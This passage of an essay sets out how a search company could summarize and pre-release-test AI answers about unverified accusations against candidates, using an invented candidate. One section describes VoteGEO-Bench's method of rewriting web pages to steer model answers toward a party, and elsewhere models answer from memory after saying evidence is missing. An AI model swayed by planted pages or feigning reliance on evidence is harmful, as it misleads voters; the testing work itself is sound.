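Sorting claims by type works only if software can tell the types apart. Supporters of abstention should allow exceptions for well-documented accusations if software rarely counts six reposts of one story as six sources. Supporters of a standard warning should drop it for stronger claims if readers can't tell a rumor from a documented report when both carry the same warning. Supporters of attribution should also drop it for stronger claims if naming a court leaves voters thinking its verdict is just another opinion. Supporters of verdicts should accept a separate rule for the first hours after a claim appears if software often declares unchecked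 claims false.

### A rule for each type of claim

A company could combine the four views like this:

| Evidence for the accusation | If the voter asks about the accusation | If the voter asks only about the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by an independent investigation | Say that it is false and how investigators know | Leave it out |
| Settled by a court or official record | State the finding and link to the record | Include it if it is relevant to the office |
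| Under official investigation | Name the authority, the stage of the case and the candidate's response | Include it if it is serious and the authority has confirmed it |
| Reported by one credible outlet | Name the outlet, its evidence and the candidate's response | Leave it out until another independent source confirms it |
| Circulating only on social media | Show a notice with links, or a short warning | Leave it out |

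The summary states the evidence plainly for refuted and settled claims, and attributes claims of the next two types to their sources. For accusations that exist only on social media, the choice between not answering and giving a warning is still open, and it depends on which leaves fewer people believing a false claim.

The formula helps explain why a report from one credible outlet is a difficult case. Suppose such reports prove true 80% of the time. With F = 3 and M = 1, the expected harm is 0.78 if 10% of readers believe the report and 0.72 if 40% do. Changing how many readers believe it makes little difference, so the company can just describe the outlet's evidence. For an anonymous video with a 10% chance of being true, the expected harm rises from 0.36 to 1.14 over the same range, so careless wording does far more damage.

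Opponents could exploit the category for official investigations. Anyone can send prosecutors a complaint about Holt and then announce that they have "referred" her. The rule should require the authority to confirm that it has opened an investigation. Until then, the complaint is only a statement by the person who sent it.

### Timing, seriousness and the voter's question

The rule doesn't necessarily need to become stricter as the vote approaches. A false accusation on the last day leaves no time for a correction, but voters who miss a true accusation that day also learn of it too late. If both harms double, so that F = 6 and M = 2, the threshold stays at 75%.

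An approaching election should change the answer only if it increases one harm more than the other or makes late accusations less likely to be true. It seems plausible that late accusations are less likely to be true, because someone planning a smear has good reason to release it when nobody has time to check. A company could test this against accusations from past elections.

Both harms grow with the seriousness of the accusation. The company can leave out a trivial one, such as an unpaid parking ticket, with little harm to anyone. For a grave accusation, F might rise to 9. If M stayed at 1, the threshold would be 90%, and a newspaper report with an 80% chance of being true would fall below it. But voters also lose more by missing a grave accusation that is true. If M rose to 3, the threshold would be 75% again. So seriousness justifies a higher standard of evidence only if it increases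 F by a larger proportion than M.

Whether the voter asked about the accusation makes a clearer difference. Of people who search only for "Ana Holt", perhaps 2% believe she took a bribe. If a warning introduces the accusation and leaves 15% believing it, the loss rises from about 0.24 to 0.53. For people who asked about the bribe, the same warning could lower the loss, which is why the table's second and third columns differ.

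### Equal treatment of candidates

A fair rule treats the same evidence the same way for every candidate. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies ideas about fairness to working software, argues that if an error does equal harm whichever group it affects, the same threshold should apply to both. So F and M can't depend on Holt's party.

The same threshold won't produce the same number of warnings for each party. If most accusations against one party's candidates came from anonymous accounts, and most accusations against the other party's candidates came from newspapers that had documents, the summaries should differ. The company would be treating the parties unfairly only if it answered differently when the evidence was similar.

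One check is to change the party's name and keep the evidence the same. Peters and colleagues replaced real names with labels such as "Party A" and found that the models' failures changed with the labels. Google did badly on a simpler comparison that Lubin reported, showing a summary for searches about cognitive decline when they named Joe Biden but not when they named Donald Trump.

Showing links for everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) examined searches that named no party or politician and found that the share of results mentioning one ranged from 7% for Bing in the EU to 59% for Google in the United States. A company that replaced its summaries with links would still have to check whose pages those links favored.

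The rule for official investigations may benefit incumbents. Their allies in office can investigate a challenger and decline to investigate the incumbent, so voters reading accurate summaries would learn of official suspicions about only the challenger. Naming the officials and their party would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

The rule could be hardest on little-known candidates. Several newsrooms may check an accusation against a senator within a day, while an accusation against a candidate for county office may stay unverified until after the vote. In States United's study, Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of all cited links and was the dominant source for questions about candidates. Many first-time candidates have no Wikipedia article, which leaves less information to include in a summary besides the accusation.

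A company could respond by setting a higher threshold for little-known candidates, since a false accusation may do more harm to someone voters know nothing else about. If F rose from 3 to 5, the threshold would rise from 75% to 83%. But a true accusation also tells voters more about a little-known candidate than about a famous senator, and a higher threshold would protect little-known candidates who are corrupt. It seems fairer to keep one threshold and put more work into finding the evidence. When no newsroom has covered an accusation, the company could have staff search for local records. It could also give every candidate the same way to submit documents. This work would cost more in a county race than in a Senate race, and far fewer people would see the result.

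## How to test each option before release

A search company can test all four answers before any voter sees them. It runs its software on accusations from past elections, using the pages that were online at the time, and checks the answers against what reporters later found. The test also needs human readers, because an error count doesn't measure what voters believe after reading an answer.

### Collecting the claims

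The test set should include both accusations that proved true and ones that proved false, because software that denied everything would get a perfect score if every claim were false. CORDA's *Civic Information Reliability*, an open set of tests for language models, mixes confirmed-true and confirmed-false claims about American elections in its questions on election integrity. It scores answers for accuracy, calibrated uncertainty and appropriate refusal.

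Fact-checking archives are the easiest place to find claims to test, but they give a skewed sample because fact-checkers prefer claims that are already famous. A search company can also check its own records for times when people suddenly began searching for a candidate's name with a word such as "bribe" or "arrested", and pay researchers to find out what happened. This would add claims from county races and accusations that nobody ever settled.

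Each claim needs two labels, one for what the available pages supported at the time and one for what turned out to be true. Twelve hours after the video, the first label for "Ana Holt took a bribe" is "unverified", whatever reporters find later. If the software calls the accusation false that night and a fact-checker agrees two days later, the test should still count an error, because the software was guessing.

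### Inventing candidates

A language model may have learned during training how an old accusation ended, so it may answer correctly without evidence. Peters and colleagues tested Claude and Qwen on German parties' positions after removing the evidence. Both models usually acknowledged that it was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Of those answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. A test that scored only accuracy would have given the models credit for ignoring that the evidence was missing.

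The company can prevent this by giving real accusations to invented candidates like Holt. It also has to change the places, dates and unusual details, since a model might identify the James Talarico case from the fake former student alone. Before using each disguised case, testers should ask the model about it with search turned off and discard the case if the answer includes the real outcome.

A smaller set of tests should keep real names, because tests with invented names miss a common source of error, confusion between people with similar names. The candidates for the US Senate in Alaska in 2026 included both Dan Sullivan and Daniel J. Sullivan Jr., according to Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*. Software that correctly handles questions about the invented Ana Holt could still attribute one Sullivan's record to the other.

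### Freezing the search results

The company then saves the search results for each claim as they stood 1, 12 and 48 hours after it appeared. Every version of the software gets the same pages, so a difference between two answers can't come from a change in the web. For Holt, the saved sets might look like this:

| Time after the video | Pages in the set | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The video and two reposts | An anonymous account has accused Holt |
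| 12 hours | The ten pages from the first night | The accusation is unverified, and Holt denies it |
| 48 hours, first version | The ten pages and a fact-check with an alibi | The accusation is false |
| 48 hours, second version | The ten pages and a report with bank records | A contractor paid Holt, for reasons not yet established |
| 48 hours, third version | The ten pages and 20 more reposts | The accusation is still unverified |

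The third version matters because software might treat the passage of time, or a larger pile of reposts, as confirmation.

The safest method is to start saving search results now, each time a new accusation spreads, because old results are difficult to rebuild. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) compared Google results from seven days spread across the 2024 presidential campaign. For background questions, such as which controversies involved Donald Trump, 12.5% of the pages appeared on all seven days, while none did for questions about recent stories. Zhang and Xiao rebuilt past results from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and used the current page when they found no archived copy. Doing this would be risky for accusations, because the current page may contain a correction that readers didn't have when the accusation first spread.

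### Questions, repeats and swaps

Testers should check each claim with a neutral question, a leading question such as "Why did Ana Holt take the bribe?", and a search for the candidate's name alone. On the first night, the answer to the name-only search should leave out the bribe claim.

Testers should run each question several times, because a model can answer it differently each time. They should also shuffle the pages between runs. When Peters and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages about a German party, GPT and Qwen often accepted whichever came first. If the fact-check about Holt always came first, software that favors the first page would look better than it is.

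With 600 claims, three points in time, three questions and five runs, the company would collect 27,000 answers for each option, or 108,000 for all four. Software can do this in hours, so preparing 600 good claims would take longer.

To test for unequal treatment, the company changes one fact about the candidate and keeps the evidence the same. Holt becomes a Republican instead of a Democrat, a man instead of a woman, or a sitting official instead of a challenger. Related details, such as her opponent's party or the pronouns on every page, are changed to match.

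Testers can also vary the identity of the voter asking the question. In a study of the 2024 election, researchers added phrases such as "I am a Republican" or "I am a woman" to their questions, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

### Earlier tests with fixed search results

The closest precedent is the experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, by Nick Hagar, which tested whether a single remembered fact about a user changes the sources that an AI system cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterms, using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Nine of the articles were split evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

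Before each question, the model received either no information about the user or one remembered fact, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar ran every combination of model, question and fact ten times, for 3,000 answers. Each answer given with a fact had a matching answer given without one, produced by the same model from the same articles in the same order.

When the sentence about the user named a publisher they liked, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. Describing the user as a Republican moved the citations politically to the right. The finding most relevant to Holt was that the models cited the false or conspiratorial article 6.3 percentage points more often when the user was described as distrusting mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the election. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing such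 articles in 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them.

Hagar also included a sentence unrelated to politics, which said that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. This sentence had no detectable effect on average, which suggests that the content of the other sentences caused the changes. A test of summaries about Holt could use the same check by adding a harmless page to the search results.

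A company copying this design would need to fix two problems. Hagar counted every citation of a false article, including those in answers that criticized it, so the count doesn't show how often answers endorsed the claim. The search tool also returned the same articles whatever the query, so the experiment couldn't detect a badly worded search.

The five questions came from the LLM Election Observatory, an ongoing project that collects AI systems' answers to election questions and the articles they cite. Hagar took 40 of the 50 articles from answers the Observatory had collected in September 2026. This made the test more realistic, because AI systems had already cited those articles when answering the same questions. For three of the questions, the records contained too few right-leaning articles, so Hagar had to look elsewhere.

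VoteGEO-Bench uses fixed pages to study manipulation. Zhang and Xiao had a language model rewrite one page in a set to give a chosen party more prominence, then compared the answers before and after. Of the 11 rewriting methods they tried, the two that worked best were reorganizing the page and stressing how the party differed from its rivals. In the American test, stressing differences raised the Democrats' share of the text about parties by about 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

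Those effects are small, and Zhang and Xiao also measured how much answers changed when nobody had rewritten anything. In one comparison, the share of answers mentioning the party changed by 1.4 percentage points by chance. A company could use the same method to test attacks on candidates. For example, it could rewrite one of the reposts about Holt to resemble a news report and check whether the summary starts to treat it as one.

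### What counts as repeating a claim

The repeat rate, which applies to all four options, is the share of questions for which the software repeats a false or unsupported claim as fact. The rate depends on how testers classify answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, as an older NewsGuard audit illustrates.

In *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network. It gave each chatbot three prompts per story: a neutral question, a question based on the premise that the story was true, and a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the story as fact in 152 of the 570 responses, repeated it with a disclaimer in 29, avoided answering in 144, and debunked it in 245.

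| What counts as a failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the story as fact | 152 of 570 | 26.7% |
| Repeating it, with or without a disclaimer | 181 of 570 | 31.8% |
| Anything except a debunk | 325 of 570 | 57.0% |
| Repeating it as fact, leaving out refusals | 152 of 426 | 35.7% |

NewsGuard's headline figure was the second one. Supporters of abstention would count the 144 refusals as successes, while people who want a summary to state the evidence would count the same 144 refusals as failures, because the stories were already known to be false.

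The category "repeats with a disclaimer" is too broad for unverified claims, because it includes both "Ana Holt reportedly took a bribe" and a careful answer that opens by saying nobody knows whether she did. Testers should record separately whether an answer states the claim as fact, adds only a vague hedge, explains what evidence is missing, or attributes the claim to a named source. They should count refusals in the total and report them in their own column.

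NewsGuard's third prompt type is a request for help writing propaganda. A voter asking about Holt doesn't want that, so a company should test such requests separately and leave them out of the repeat rate for summaries.

### Measures for each option

Each option can fail in ways that the repeat rate misses, so each needs its own measures:

| Option | What to measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
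| No summary | New accusations that still get a summary | "Did Holt take a bribe?" slips past the filter |
| No summary | Settled questions that get no answer | The software won't say who won in 2020 |
| Warning | Calibration | Two claims get the same wording, but one type proves true far more often |
| Warning | Hedges on established facts | "Allegedly convicted" after a court verdict |
| Naming the source | Citation support | The link leads to a page that doesn't mention the bribe |
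| Naming the source | Correct speaker | The opponent's charge appears as a finding |
| Naming the source | Independent origins | Six reposts become "six sources" |
| Stating the evidence | Correct verdicts | The summary still says "unverified" after a sound fact-check |
| Stating the evidence | Verdicts without evidence | The summary calls the claim false on the first night |

Test results have to show both how often the software declines to summarize new accusations and how often it fails to answer settled questions, because software that refuses every question would get a perfect score on the first measure alone. The company should also record how long the restriction stays in place after the first reliable report enters the results.

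The company should test each warning on enough claims to estimate how often claims with that wording prove true. If about 10% of the claims labeled "We found no news report that confirms this" prove true, the company needs around 140 of them to estimate that share to within five percentage points. The test should also include court convictions and certified election results, to check whether the software hedges established facts.

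For attribution, testers should write down in advance who said what and which pages copy each other. They should report separately whether the cited page supports each sentence and whether the sentence names the right speaker, because an average would hide sentences that pass one check and fail the other. Some test cases should include an impostor, like the one in the fake Talarico videos.

Testers should count wrongly cleared candidates separately from wrongly condemned ones, since the two mistakes harm different people. Some answers also contradict themselves. Peters and colleagues, for example, saw models output that the evidence was missing and then answer from memory. If a summary says that no report confirms the bribe and then concludes that Holt is innocent, it has given a verdict without evidence.

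### How many cases are enough

If the software answers questions about 100 separate accusations and never repeats one as fact, the company can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the largest error rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors.

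A test needs about 600 cases with no errors to show that an option presents false or unsupported claims as fact less than 0.5% of the time, or about 950 cases if it finds one error. If 100,000 people ask about accusations in the last week of a campaign, a 0.5% error rate means 500 of them would read a false or unsupported claim presented as fact.

Comparing two parties takes a different calculation. With the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of cases needed for each party is roughly

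n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. If the software makes errors about 5% of one party's candidates and 10% of the other's, the formula gives about 430 cases for each party. Detecting a gap between 5% and 7% would take about 2,200 each. Swapping labels makes this easier, since every accusation can serve once with a Democratic candidate and once with a Republican one. The company may then need fewer than 430 accusations, because the evidence in each pair is identical.

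Swapping also gives the comparison a clear standard, because the two versions should get the same treatment. Ordinary search results have no such standard, so whether a party looks favored or neglected can depend on the baseline. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* compared how often parties appeared in search results and chatbot answers against several baselines: equal shares, past election results, polls and news coverage.

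### Why repeated questions are not separate cases

Asking about 20 accusations 30 times each would not give a company 600 independent cases. The software will probably either recognize that the pages about Holt are copies in most of the 30 runs or miss it in most of them.

The usual correction is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per accusation and ρ measures how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 600 answers provide about as much information as 39 independent cases. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 20, and finding no repeats shows only that the repeat rate is below about 14%.

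Zhang and Xiao ran into this problem when they tested whether describing the voter changed the effect of rewriting a page. Seven of their 90 comparisons looked statistically significant at first. None remained significant after they grouped the answers by question and corrected for the number of comparisons. Even with no real effects, 90 tests at the usual 5% level would produce four or five significant results by chance.

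The same problem limits two of the findings above. NewsGuard's 570 answers concern only 19 stories, so they are better evidence about those stories than about false stories in general. Hagar's result on false articles is based on only five articles. The increase was no longer statistically significant when Hagar left out either of two questions, but the effects of naming a favorite publisher held up in every such check.

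Repeated runs are still useful for finding unstable answers. The company can ask about each accusation five times and count the result as clean only if all five answers are clean. Each accusation then gives one result, so 600 accusations give 600 cases, provided they aren't minor variations on the same few stories.

### Errors by automated graders

Nobody can read 108,000 answers closely, so other language models have to grade most of them. Peters and colleagues used three smaller models from different families than the ones they were testing. The graders answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer added unsupported claims, and the majority decided. Separate rules then turned these observations into scores, so that the result wouldn't depend on a grader's own standard for a good answer.

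The three models used as graders were not fully consistent. When Peters and colleagues had each model grade the same answers for impartiality three times, one model's verdicts varied on 1.3% of the items, another's on 6.3% and the third's on 9.2%. No people checked the grades, so the only evidence that the grades were right is that the models agreed with each other.

When repeats are rare, small grading errors can greatly distort the measured repeat rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, and the grader catches 90% of repeats but wrongly flags 2% of clean answers. It would flag about 15 of 600 answers, about 12 of them wrongly. The measured repeat rate would be 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

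People should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The company also needs to measure how often the grader misses an answer that repeats an unverified claim. It can plant 300 answers that repeat a claim in different ways. These should include subtle ones, such as "Holt's bribe, which she denies". If the grader catches all 300, its miss rate for such answers is probably below 1%.

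### An experiment with readers

These tests measure what the software writes. To choose among four well-written answers, the company also needs to know what people believe after reading them. It could recruit voting-age adults and show them a realistic search page, with working links, about an invented candidate.

Half of the participants would first see a post accusing Holt, and the other half would see an unrelated post about her. Each person would then see one of the four answers from the first night, chosen at random: links with a notice, a warning, an attributed account, or a statement of what the evidence shows. The four groups that saw the accusation represent voters who ask about the alleged bribe, and the other four represent people who learn of it from the search page.

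Afterward, participants would estimate the chance that Holt took the bribe, rate her as a person and say whether they would vote for her. They would also say whether they thought the search company believed the accusation. The software would record which links they opened. For the group that saw only links, those records would show whether the notice leads people to better information or to the reposts.

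Two days later, the same people would answer the questions again. Half would then learn that a fact-checker had refuted the accusation, and the other half that reporters had confirmed it. A summary that kept belief in the accusation low at first would be a poor choice if its readers still rejected the accusation after reporters confirmed it.

The company needs about 600 people in each group, or 4,800 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of the four answers. That number already accounts for the six comparisons this involves. The company should recruit more people to make up for those who don't return after two days.

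The experiment should include candidates other than Holt, because participants might react to something specific to bribery or to her photograph. A dozen candidates with different accusations, parties and backgrounds would give a more general result. All of them should be fictional, so that no real person's reputation suffers, and participants should learn at the end that the candidates were invented.

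The experiment would measure the share of readers who believe the accusation after reading each answer, replacing the made-up figures in the earlier comparison of harms. It can't determine how much worse it is to believe a false accusation than to miss a true one.

### Fixing the thresholds in advance

Before running the final test, the company should write down the results it requires for release. To use illustrative numbers, it might require confidence that the repeat rate is below 0.5%, refusals on no more than 2% of settled questions, and no detectable gap between the parties in 430 swapped cases. Setting these limits beforehand prevents managers who want to launch from accepting whatever results the software gets.

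The company should also limit the number of attempts. Software with a true repeat rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing a 600-case test without an error. If the company runs ten such tests with new claims each time, the software has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Reusing the same claims would be worse, since engineers would have fixed those particular mistakes.

But a rule that allows no errors can reject good software. Software with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail the 600-case test about 45% of the time. A 950-case test that permits one error supports the same conclusion and would fail that software only about 25% of the time, so the extra claims are worth collecting.

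Publishing the method lets others check it. ISD printed its English and Spanish questions and one of its grading prompts in the appendices to its report on chatbots and elections. A search company could do the same with part of its test and keep the rest secret so those questions don't end up in a model's training data.

### A limited rollout

Even if the results are good, the company should first run the software during a real campaign without showing the summaries to voters. Employees can compare the summaries with the news. This tests live searches, which tests on frozen pages can't do, without letting false answers mislead voters.

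The company could then release the feature to a small share of users, but this would reveal little about how it handles accusations. Suppose people run a million election searches a day, the trial includes 1% of them, and one in 10,000 concerns a new accusation. The trial would produce, on average, one relevant answer a day. The company would have to look for such searches deliberately and have someone read each answer soon after it appears.

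A random trial also means that two voters in the same race get different information about the same candidate. It would be fairer to test each option on whole elections, starting with ones that are months away, so that everyone asking about a race gets the same type of answer.

Part of the trial should run in people's own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes such a test by a Princeton University group. It argues that many audits, including the LLM Election Observatory, overlook how people use chatbots, because researchers typically query the models through a programming interface with no user history.

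In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 people in five states installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of the user turned on and twice with it turned off. Repeating the question under each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two language models from different companies rated the answers for political slant, with no indication of which answers had used memory.

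With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, the analysis is preliminary, and none of the published examples concerns an accusation against a candidate. Still, a company that tested its summaries only in new accounts could miss a tendency to tell Holt's supporters that she is innocent and her opponents that she isn't.

### A timed correction drill

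The company should also find out how fast it can remove a false summary. Testers would plant the sentence "Ana Holt is under investigation" in a closed copy of the search engine, and someone playing her campaign manager would complain through the public form. The staff handling complaints should not know it is a drill.

Testers would record when the complaint arrived, when a person read it, when that person decided and when the sentence disappeared. They would then repeat the search in other languages, from other places and with different wording. The next day they would check whether the model had written a similar claim, such as "Holt faces a criminal probe".

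The drill should take place on a Saturday night, when an attack would do the most damage. One complaint should go to the wrong email address, as the Munich publishers' first complaint did. Another should ask the company to remove a true, well-documented story, because candidates will try this too and could easily abuse a system that deletes whatever they object to.

If 1,000 people an hour see the sentence, 2,000 will see the false claim before a correction that takes two hours, and 24,000 before one that takes a day. The company should set the time limit before the drill, as it does for the other thresholds.

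### What no test before release can catch

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, give four reasons why a single test becomes outdated or misses what users see. AI systems change often, their answers disappear, they work inside larger products, and they increasingly adapt to each user. AI Watchman, a project they work on, tests models every week on hundreds of social issues. In September 2025, its measurements indicated that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills. The rate returned to normal a week later, so a test run in August or October would have missed the change.

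The company therefore has to keep testing after release. The largest early example is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which varied users' identities and put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day for about four months. Asking the same questions each time made the answers easy to compare, but the researchers could not adapt the questions to new events. For accusations, a company needs both a fixed set of questions and new ones written within hours of each new claim.

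Outsiders can do some of this testing. Voting Monitor measures daily how consumer AI products answer questions about 2026 races, and has collected 274,931 answers. It includes an Alaska state senate race, where everyone else could easily miss an unchecked accusation.

People who want to harm a candidate will adapt to whatever the company releases. Testers can try known tricks, but publishing false accusations on the open web to see whether the search engine picks them up would mislead voters.

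A small daily test can detect a sudden failure but may miss a slow decline at first. Suppose the company checks 100 separate accusations every morning. If an update raises the repeat rate to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one error that day is over 99%. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, the chance is 39%, so several days may pass before anyone notices.
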